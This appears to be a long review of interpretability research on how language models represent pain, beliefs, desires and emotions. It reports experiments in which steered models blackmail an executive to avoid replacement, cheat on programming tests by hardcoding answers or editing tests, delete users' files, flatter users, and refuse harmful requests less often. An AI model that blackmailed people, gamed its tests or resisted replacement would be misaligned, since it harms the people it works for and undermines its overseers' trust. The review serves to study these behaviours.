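The pain direction seems to track harm to whoever speaks next, rather than to the assistant in particular, so it may not conflict with the finding that Claude has no emotion vectors reserved for the assistant. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant is also the next speaker. To separate the two, Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply. Harm to the next speaker still scored higher than the other speaker's suffering in all 25 models, though the gap shrank by about a quarter. Introducing the next speaker as Marie Curie, a talking teapot or a masochist also made little difference, though the models did not always stay in character.

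In another version, the lines were dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing, so the model was neither the target of the insults nor about to speak as the target. The gap fell to 22% of its original size, while the overall spread of scores fell only by about half.

These results fit a present-speaker direction for pain, like Claude's present-speaker vectors for emotions. Activation along this direction would not rise for a user with a kidney stone, even if the model represented the user's pain, because the model could represent that pain along a separate other-speaker direction. Fear activation could still rise at the same point, since someone who hears about a friend's kidney stone is more likely to feel worried than to feel pain.

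So the two studies are compatible, but models may still have a representation specific to the assistant. Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as a threat of shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the next speaker was a human, an animal or an object. This small drop appeared in 16 of the 25 models. Researchers could investigate this by writing two-speaker dialogues in which each speaker is randomly in pain or not, and extracting all four sets of vectors from the same open model.

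### The button test and its coverage

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the pain direction affects choices. They first fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models, because the originals usually answered that an AI feels no pain. While steering a model, they described two buttons and asked it to name one. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete a user's poems and photos of their children.

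| Alternative button | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Turns on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |

The model was not trying to relieve its pain. When the researchers told the model that the harmful button would also relieve its pain, it chose that button less often (55% instead of 75%). When relief had no downside, steering with the pain direction made the model less likely to choose it (56% instead of 86%). When the other button did nothing, the model deleted its own weights as often as it deleted the photos.

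The choices may not reflect a preference for harm either. When the researchers asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions 52% of the time. Most of the effects disappeared at half the steering strength, and at 1.5 times the strength, the choices depended on which button came first.

*What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the first version of the study argued that models would harm users to relieve simulated pain. The researchers removed this claim in a revision, but headlines repeating it remain online. Salvaggio adds that the models only wrote the names of buttons and did not press any. The article compares the study with a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified Claude's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude began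 to answer as if it were the bridge, and nobody treated those answers as evidence that it was.

More careful coverage could also mislead readers. Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, made clear, as the researchers do, that the study does not show that models feel anything. But the article's main example was the button that promised relief, so readers could easily assume that relief was the motive. Lake also reported Berg's view that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain". Nine days later, the researchers published the role-swap results, which suggest that the strong response more likely depends on who speaks next.

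Insults alone did not lead the model to choose harm. The researchers took 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the model and, without steering, offered it the same choice between deleting the photos and doing nothing. It never chose to delete them in 560 trials.

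## How do models represent what people believe and intend?

People's beliefs can be wrong, so to predict what someone will say or do, a model has to represent what that person believes separately from the facts. Language models do this, and in very simple stories, researchers have traced how a model stores a belief and looks it up. Much less is known about how models represent desires and intentions.

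Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether someone can track what another person believes. In one example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? The right answer is oat milk, even though the pitcher now contains almond milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap, so the right answer is almond milk. A fair test needs both versions, because a model that always named the first milk would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong.

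### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like Noor's to look for both points of view in Mistral-7B. They followed each story with a statement about the pitcher and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained two linear probes on each head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

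| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. When predicting whether Noor believed it, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

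Noor's belief is harder to read because it depends on two facts. Let v be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let f be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Noor believes the statement when v × f is 1. Suppose a head contained only v and f. A linear probe would calculate av + bf + c and predict "yes" if the total was positive. In the two rows where Noor believes the statement, the totals are a + b + c and −a − b + c. In the other two rows, they are a − b + c and −a + b + c. Each pair adds up to 2c. To get all four rows right, the probe would need 2c to be positive for the first pair and zero or negative for the second, which is impossible. It could get at most three rows right, or 75%. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined the two facts.

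Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B answered questions about such stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Both" means a model got the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same story right.

| Steering | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
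|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Character believes the statement | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Character believes it, but it is false | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered according to the facts, whatever the character had seen. Steering towards "the character believes it" hardly helped, but steering towards a false belief nearly doubled the number of stories Mistral got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions. In DeepSeek, the same kind of direction improved false-belief answers but worsened true-belief ones, and the number of stories it got right in both versions barely changed. Steering may simply have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken. The directions affected both models' answers, but only Mistral clearly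 became better at distinguishing true beliefs from false ones.

### Fragile readings

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended this work to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models. Probes could usually read the facts from the first few layers, but the character's belief only from the middle layers onward. That order makes sense if a model has to work out the facts and what the character saw before it can combine them. Probe accuracy improved with model size and, especially in small models, with fine-tuning. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the results were not due to the probes' many adjustable weights.

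The researchers also changed the wording in four ways. They added ten random tokens to the statement, added a second statement from an unrelated story, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or stated what the character had believed at the start. None of these changes affects the correct answer, yet some reduced the accuracy of probes for the character's belief. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that the probes were sensitive even to changes that should have made the task easier.

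Models that process video have similar weaknesses. Li, Liu and colleagues built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with text descriptions, in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025). Two characters move around three rooms on a grid, and a closed door keeps a character from seeing what happens on the other side. If the door stays open, the character's belief should be true.

With video and text together, GPT-4o got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It had apparently learned the usual answer to this kind of puzzle and ignored the open door. People scored 99.9% on both. These models are now old, and even then ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro got every basic question right when given only the text.

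In two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues found attention heads from which probes could read the character's point of view, and they steered those heads. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right for only 0.8% of pairs. In about 94% of pairs it got exactly one right, as it would by giving the same answer whether the door was open or closed. Steering raised the score for both to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

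The result for Qwen2-VL is hard to interpret because the reported scores conflict. After steering, the model answered 60.4% of the true-belief questions and 97.4% of the false-belief questions correctly. It must therefore have answered both questions correctly in at least 57.8% of pairs (60.4 + 97.4 − 100), but the paper gives 31.2%.

### How a model looks up a belief

Probes can show that a belief is readable, but not how the model computed it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container, and the prompt includes the rule that characters know only what they do or see. A version set in Noor's coffee shop might be: "Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. Then Sam fills a flask with almond milk."

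The model gives each character, container and drink a tag that records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. Noor, the pitcher and "oat" are all tagged as first, while Sam, the flask and "almond" are tagged as second. The model uses these tags to answer "What does Noor believe the pitcher contains?"

| Step | What happens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The tokens for Noor and the pitcher carry the tags "first character" and "first container" | 20–34 |
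| Binding | The token "oat" holds copies of those two tags, along with its own tag, "first drink" | 33–38 |
| Finding the tag | Copies of Noor's and the pitcher's tags reach the last token of the prompt, match the copies at "oat" and bring back "first drink" | From about 34 |
| Finding the word | The last token uses "first drink" to find "oat" and retrieves the word itself | 52–56 |

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model puts one copy of a piece of information beside content it may need and another where it later needs that content. Attention then connects the two copies, so the model can retrieve the content without having to predict questions about the story.

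Suppose, for illustration, that each matching tag adds 4 to a drink's attention score. If the question is about Noor and the pitcher, "oat" matches on both tags and scores 8, while "almond" matches on neither and scores 0. Attention converts these scores into weights of e⁸/(e⁸ + 1), or 99.97%, for "oat" and 0.03% for "almond". If the question is about Noor and the flask, each drink matches on only one tag and gets a weight of 50%. The correct answer in that case is "unknown", because Noor didn't see Sam fill the flask.

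The best evidence for the tags comes from copying activations between stories. Suppose the question is what Sam believes the flask contains, and the right answer is "almond". In a second story, Sam first fills the flask with soy milk, and then Noor fills the pitcher with rice milk, so the right answer to the same question is "soy". If researchers copy the last token's activation from the second story into the first, the model's answer could stay "almond", change to "soy", or change to "oat", which is the right answer in neither story.

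Prakash and colleagues used different drinks in their own stories. When they copied activations from layers after 56, the model's answer was the equivalent of "soy". When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the answer was the equivalent of "oat", the first drink in the original story. The activation at those layers must therefore have contained "first drink" rather than the name of a drink. This result is difficult to explain if the model was simply passing the answer forward.

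### When one character can see another

If the story also includes the sentence "Noor can observe Sam's actions," Noor should know that the flask contains almond milk. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates another tag for this sentence and uses it at later tokens to look back and retrieve information about Sam. That information is probably Sam's character tag, which would let the model answer "almond" to a question about Noor and the flask. The researchers could not confirm exactly what the model retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

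They did find out when the retrieval happens. They copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which the character can't, to see if the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. This would be expected if the lookback requires the two copies of a tag to match, since changing only one creates a mismatch.

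In Noor's original story, both baristas put milk in the same pitcher. The same mechanism would presumably lead from Noor's tag to oat milk if she missed the swap and to the coworker's almond milk if she saw it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, the dataset that includes Noor's story.

The researchers traced the mechanism only in stories that the model answered correctly, so their account describes how a capable model succeeds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly when the stories had no sentences about visibility and 92% when they did. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%, respectively.

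Lookbacks could also help explain why belief probes are fragile. Zhu and colleagues, like Bortoletto and colleagues, read activations at the last token after a story and a statement, without asking a question. If the model leaves information at the relevant words until a question calls for it, Noor's belief may not be represented at that last token. The probe might then fail even though the model could correctly answer a question about her.

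### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In humans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about photographs that are out of date in the same way. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has machinery for thinking about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for a similar difference in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

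In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third version is a short Python program. After `b = a.copy()`, changing list `a` leaves `b` with its old values, but after `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. In all three cases, the model must output either the old value or the current one.

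The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into a matching prompt. A head's effect was

s = [z′(new) − z′(old)] − [z(new) − z(old)],

where z and z′ are the scores of an answer before and after copying, "old" is the correct answer to the prompt, and "new" is the answer that copying should produce.

Heads in layers 29 to 35 track whether a belief, photograph or variable differs from the current state of the world, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieves the answer. When both things changed at once, the sum of the effects measured separately predicted the heads' effects almost perfectly (r = 0.98). The heads that track a difference also had similar effects across the three tasks (correlations of 0.76 to 0.87).

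Steering directions from one task also worked in the others. On questions about beliefs, a direction from photographs had 111% of the effect of a direction from beliefs, and a direction from Python had 75%. Transfer into Python was weaker, at 36% from beliefs and 39% from photographs. Sahin and colleagues had chosen the heads for their role in beliefs. The mechanism is shared but probably not identical across the tasks.

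This weakens the case that models have a special system for other minds, but doesn't rule one out. Each question had only two plausible answers, so a signal meaning "use the old value" was enough to answer it. Suppose Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, a customer thinks it contains soy milk, and it really contains almond milk. That signal couldn't distinguish Noor's outdated belief from the customer's, but the character tags that Prakash and colleagues found could. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together, with the general signal selecting the old or current value and a lookback finding the right word.

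Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, reach a compatible conclusion from sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." In their account, the model stores the colour without marking it as Anna's belief or as fact, and separates the two when it reaches the question and selects a colour.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in Pythia models that help separate world knowledge, personal belief and beliefs attributed to others. The heads form during pretraining, around when the corresponding abilities appear. Testing the heads on outdated photographs and Python variables would show whether they are specific to beliefs.

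### Less tidy stories

Models that do well on the classic task can still do badly on longer stories. In a 2025 test cited by Sahin and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, then selected the ones that were hard for models. Accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are not typical scores, because the stories were chosen for their difficulty, and newer models may do better. Sahin and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers. Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at an adult level on questions about beliefs about beliefs, while Lupu and colleagues found that model agents did worse than people in a game that depends on what teammates and opponents know.

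Some errors come from single words. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed Olmo2 and Pythia models through training. Verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even when the character knew the truth. This is a reasonable guess, because people often say "she thinks" when they doubt that someone is right, but it is wrong when the story makes clear what the character saw. Olmo2 13B also mixed up the characters, so its answers about one who always knew where an object was depended partly on what the other knew.

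*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 open models with people. Larger models were more sensitive to characters' beliefs and predicted people's answers better, but no model fully accounted for how a character's knowledge affected those answers. People may therefore rely on something besides the patterns in language, although a better model of those patterns might account for more of the effect.

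### What people want

What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. If Noor wants to serve oat milk and thinks the pitcher contains it, she will probably pour. Zhu and colleagues found that directions from questions about beliefs also helped with questions about actions, raising Mistral's accuracy on actions based on false beliefs from 30% to 40%. The directions were sensitive to the words in a story that described what the character wanted and what the character saw.

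Much less research decodes desires or intentions themselves. The clearest example is *They Infer What You Meant* by Kwon (2026), which studied people who share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some want recognition and others want criticism. Kwon calls what they want communicative intent, though in everyday terms it is closer to a desire for a certain kind of reply.

Kwon ended both kinds of message with the same words, so only the earlier part showed what the sender wanted. Kwon then tested the probes on messages with phrasings that were not in the training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, while a classifier that used only word counts scored 48%. Probes also reached 100% in five other models.

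In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or would go in a portfolio. The probes were 87 to 95% accurate across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts. Mentioning a birthday present also makes a message sound warmer, so Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes therefore detected more than warmth, but only slightly more in the Llama model.

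Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. Qwen2.5-3B represented what the sender wanted but still tended to offer feedback by default. When people wanted recognition, only 65% of its replies left out unsolicited feedback. Steering raised this to 98%, but only after Kwon searched for a suitable layer and used the probe's weights as the direction. Using the difference between average activations didn't work. At the strength needed, steering could also override an explicit request for criticism.

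*Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied desires in real negotiations. In one set of conversations, pairs of people divided food, water and firewood, and the researchers tried to recover each person's priorities from Llama-3 activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, linear probes were right about one person 10 to 28% of the time and about both people 2 to 4% of the time. If a correct answer means the full order of the three items, guessing would be right about 17% of the time for one person and 3% for both, so the probes did little better than chance.

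The researchers also trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations. It recovered both people's priorities in up to 46% of conversations. But this model received activations for the entire conversation, while the linear probes received only those for the last token, so it may have inferred the priorities itself from information about the text in those activations. The score therefore shows that the activations contain the clues needed to infer the priorities, but not that Llama had already inferred them.

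Changing the activations to emphasise beliefs, desires or intentions produced replies that evaluators preferred 63% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and 67% in the 8-billion one. Prakash and colleagues traced step by step how a model works out beliefs, but neither this study nor Kwon's does the same for desires. Researchers have studied intentions, in the sense of decisions, even less.

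### One map for all mental states

The psychologists Diana Tamir and Mark Thornton have proposed that people organise all mental states along three dimensions: rationality, social impact and valence. For example, planning is more rational than panic, and jealousy usually affects other people more than sleepiness does. Beliefs and emotions would then be points in the same space rather than separate kinds of thing.

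Research on models has concentrated on valence. Studies such as those by Zhu and colleagues and Kwon examine one kind of mental state at a time, so they can't show whether a model arranges the whole set in this way. Researchers could test it by computing vectors for several dozen states, from planning and doubt to jealousy and sleepiness, with the method already used for emotions. They could then predict the distance between any two states i and j from human ratings:

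d(i, j) = b₀ + b₁|R(i) − R(j)| + b₂|S(i) − S(j)| + b₃|V(i) − V(j)|,

where R, S and V are the ratings for rationality, social impact and valence. Since valence is already prominent in most models, the informative result would be how much better the predictions become when R and S are included. The list would need plenty of unemotional states, because a list of emotions alone leaves little variation in rationality to detect.

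## Does changing an emotion direction change behaviour as the theories predict?

Two theories can agree about how a model arranges emotions and still disagree about what those emotions do. Steering can help to separate them. If only valence and arousal mattered for a behaviour, the effect of steering towards an emotion e would depend only on its two ratings, roughly as

effect(e) = b₁V(e) + b₂A(e),

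where b₁ and b₂ are constants for that behaviour. Fear and anger have nearly the same ratings, so they would have nearly the same effect. Emotions on opposite sides of Russell's circle would have opposite effects. The other theories allow larger differences between neighbours. In appraisal theory, for example, anger involves blaming someone, so it should lead to action against that person.

According to *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), earlier steering studies mostly checked whether a model's text showed the intended emotion. The vectors that Xing and colleagues derived from images changed which emotion a model predicted. Neither result is much evidence of how a model acts. Sofroniew and colleagues tested behaviour more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, measuring preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery. Valence predicts some of their results well, but valence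 and arousal together fail to predict others.

### Preferences mostly follow valence

The researchers listed 64 activities, from explaining science to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices to Elo scores, the rating system that chess players use. An activity rated d points above another should win a share of

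1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374 and the fraud 583.

They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. An activity that normally wins half its comparisons would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. A gain of 212 would still leave the fraud at 795, far below formatting tables.

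Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with 35 emotions. The more closely an emotion's activity had tracked Claude's preferences beforehand, the more steering with that emotion changed those preferences (r = 0.85). The emotions associated with preferred activities were mostly pleasant (r = 0.76 with valence) and tended to be low in arousal. These results fit the circumplex well, perhaps because asking what someone prefers is almost the same as asking what they find pleasant.

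The steering was very strong, however. It used a strength of 0.5, at which Claude no longer mentioned the fraud when asked to describe it. For comparison, the researchers measured cosines between the 171 vectors and Claude's activations just before its replies to a separate set of prompts. The averages ranged only from −0.04 to 0.05. Adding a vector at strength 0.5 to an activation at right angles to it produces a cosine of

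0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45,

about nine times the highest of those averages. Single tokens vary more than averages do, but this is probably well outside the normal range. The main blackmail results are easier to trust in this respect, because they used a strength of 0.05, which adds only about 0.05 to the cosine.

### Blackmail doesn't fit on two axes

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. The table shows the rates with steering at a strength of 0.05.

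| Vector | Towards the emotion | Away from the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Each figure comes from steering with one vector, although some commentary on the study treats "more desperate" and "less calm" as a single intervention. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how the released model would behave. Steering might also have changed how readily the snapshot recognised the test, which would affect the blackmail rate even if its motives stayed the same.

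These four results fit the circumplex, since desperation is unpleasant and agitated and calm is the opposite. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, although the two emotions lie on opposite sides of the circle. The results for "nervous" are even harder to reconcile with the circumplex. Nervousness is also unpleasant and agitated, yet steering away from it made blackmail more common, while steering away from "desperate" made it less common. With less nervousness, Claude confidently argued that blackmail was ethical, whereas without steering it usually expressed some moral concern even when it chose blackmail.

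*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* adds dominance as a third axis, but that probably wouldn't solve this problem, because nervous people and desperate people both tend to feel they lack control. Appraisal theory offers a better explanation, which is that desperation implies only drastic options remain, while nervousness draws attention to what could go wrong. But nobody made this prediction in advance, and appraisal theory could also have explained a nervous assistant that lashed out.

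Steering toward anger increased blackmail most at a strength of about 0.025, and blackmail became less common at higher strengths. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of bargaining, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Steering strongly away from calm often had the same result. Appraisal theory would expect anger to lead to punishing the person to blame.

The blackmail rate can therefore fall even as behaviour gets worse. It could also fall because steering disrupted Claude's planning in some general way, which might explain why "happy" and "sad" had similar effects. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how large that general effect is.

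### Cheating on impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase in the "calm" vector lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

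One task was to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function managed. The lists in the tests happened to rise in equal steps, so Claude could pass with the formula

sum = n × (first + last) / 2,

where n is the number of items. In one steered run, its code checked only the first ten numbers before using this shortcut. If a list ran from 0 to 12 but had 999 in place of 10, the code would return 78 instead of 1,067. Claude cheated on this task 30% of the time without steering. At a strength of 0.05, it always cheated when steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm", and never when steered the other way.

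In the reported example, steering towards "desperate" left no visible emotion in Claude's writing. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." An emotion vector can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone. This fits poorly with basic-emotion theory, which holds that each emotion has its own signal, although people can also hide what they feel.

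The link between desperation and cheating also appeared in an unsteered run, where the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once the shortcut passed the tests.

Evidence from open models is more limited. Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar valence axis in two of them but left steering for future work. *Breaking Bad* (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B along a direction for a task that is going badly. Steering could raise or lower the cheating rate, mainly by changing how long the model kept trying honest fixes. The model still cheated in the same way, by editing the test and giving an excuse, such as a typo. Above a strength of 0.25, steering began to impair the model.

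*Breaking Bad* distinguishes this effect from mere desperation, which gives some support to Peiris's proposal that models mainly represent situations. Emotion may still play a role, since a task that keeps going badly is also a good reason to feel desperate.

### Flattery and harshness

Valence again predicts behaviour better for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are probably wrong. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Happiness and calm affected harshness in the same direction despite differing in arousal, as did anger and fear despite differing in their appraisals.

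In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed and suggested sealing a dated painting to test the idea. When steered towards "loving", it told the user not to fear their "gift". It disagreed more bluntly when steered away from "loving". When steered away from "calm", it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

Strengthening the calm vector would reduce blackmail and cheating but increase flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly, or try to separate sycophancy from emotion altogether, though none of these vectors achieves either aim alone.

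### Steering with valence and arousal alone

The most direct test of the circumplex is to steer along its axes. Sun and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B with the valence and arousal axes they had fitted to 27 emotions. Increasing arousal made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and agree more often with users' political opinions (84% of the time, up from 78%). Decreasing arousal reduced agreement to 61% and increased refusals, even of harmless requests. Valence had less consistent effects. On one set of opinion questions, steering in either direction reduced agreement.

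The largest effects are unreliable. At a strength of 0.45, steering toward more arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to about 5%, but arousal steering at that strength also broke 29 to 71% of outputs. At 0.10, where broken outputs were rare, the refusal rate fell only to 82.5% with more arousal and rose only to 90.0% with less. Random directions changed it by up to 3 percentage points. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is better. The model needed much stronger steering, but its refusal rate ranged from 67.0% to 95.5% with almost no broken output.

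Valence and arousal can therefore influence behaviour. Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six individual emotions, so we can check whether valence and arousal are enough on their own. The table shows Llama's own ratings of each emotion, on scales from −1 to 1, and the results of steering at a strength of 0.30.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Refusal of harmful requests, emotion added | Agreement with political opinions, emotion subtracted |
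|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 97.5% | 74.4% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 98.0% | 67.2% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 98.5% | 61.4% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 95.5% | not given |

Fear and anger have almost the same ratings, but subtracting the fear vector reduced agreement by 21.0 percentage points, while subtracting the anger vector reduced it by only 3.8. A larger share of the fear vector's length might lie on the two axes, but that share would have to be more than five times the anger vector's to explain the gap. Sun and colleagues describe disgust as the single emotion with the strongest effect on sycophancy, but fear and sadness had larger effects in their results.

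The refusal results are even further from the prediction. Joy and excitement are high in arousal, so adding them should make refusals less common, but all six emotions made them more common. One possible reason is that the researchers computed each emotion vector as the difference from neutral comments. Every vector then contains a part m that all the emotions share:

v(e) = m + V(e)w₁ + A(e)w₂ + r(e),

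where w₁ and w₂ are the valence and arousal axes and r(e) is specific to the emotion. Centring removed m before the researchers fitted the axes. If m raises refusal, all six emotions could do so whatever their ratings. Steering with m alone would test this. It couldn't explain the gap between fear and anger, though, because m is the same for both.

### Emotions or words?

Sun and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why emotion affects refusal. Words typical of refusal lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal end of the model's map, so steering in that direction makes them more likely. For example, "I can't" appears in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. Once the model has begun with that phrase, it tends to refuse.

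To test this, they held the scores of 21 telltale tokens at their values from the start of the answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect. The random tokens are a weak control because most of them probably had low scores to begin with, whereas a permanently high score for a telltale token like "I" could have garbled the text.

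Even if the explanation is right for refusal, it is less convincing for Claude's cheating, which took several steps of reasoning and didn't depend on an obvious opening phrase. Refusal also has stronger causes than emotion. Steering along a direction that other researchers had identified for refusal reduced refusals of harmful requests to 2.0%, and that direction is almost at right angles (86.5°) to the valence–arousal plane.

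Ordinary text can have effects similar to those of steering, which makes it less likely that steering's effects are all artefacts of unnatural activations. When Sun and colleagues put sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead" before a request, Llama's activations shifted towards low valence and low arousal. The sentence that shifted them most increased refusals by 30%.

### What post-training changed

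Post-training also changes how active emotion directions are. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, using the same vectors for both versions. Just before the reply, "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" were more active in the final version, and "spiteful", "playful" and "exuberant" were less active. The changes were very similar for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90). When a user asked how Claude felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base version replied that it would accept the decision, while the final version described obsolescence as unsettling.

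The researchers summarise this as a shift towards lower valence and arousal, and suggest that training pushed Claude away from gushing and hostility. That would fit the steering results, in which cheerful emotions increased flattery and angry ones increased harshness. But valence and arousal don't capture the whole shift. "Serene" and "thankful" rose along with "gloomy". "Anxious", "nervous" and "scared" rose slightly, while "furious", "hostile" and "vindictive" fell, even though fear and anger are neighbours on Russell's circle. "Desperate" also fell slightly, so a gloomier Claude isn't necessarily more likely to cheat.

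Some changes in behaviour don't seem to involve these vectors much. Being free from human oversight scored 1619 Elo points in the base version's preferences and 620 in the final version's, though the scoring differed slightly because the base version's preferences were weaker. The "hostile" vector was about equally active in both versions on the words for this activity, and the "blissful" vector was slightly less active in the final one. Activation of "blissful" fell by nearly the same amount for formatting tables, but that activity's score barely changed, so something else must account for most of the 999-point drop.

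## Does one map of emotion fit every language and group of people?

Language models represent emotions in broadly similar ways in the few languages that researchers have compared, though the emotions represented as closest to a particular emotion can differ between languages. Such differences could help researchers decide between basic-emotion theory, in which all people share a core of emotions, whatever they call them, and the theory of constructed emotion, in which emotion concepts vary with language and upbringing.

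Some emotion words have no close English equivalent. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese term "mono no aware", which it translates as "the pathos of things". The term refers to a gentle sadness that beautiful things, such as cherry blossom, don't last. English speakers can understand this description and may well have had the feeling, so the lack of an English word doesn't prove that they lack the emotion. But a constructionist would expect someone who grew up with the concept to feel a single emotion when they see falling blossom more readily than someone who has to combine sadness with appreciation.

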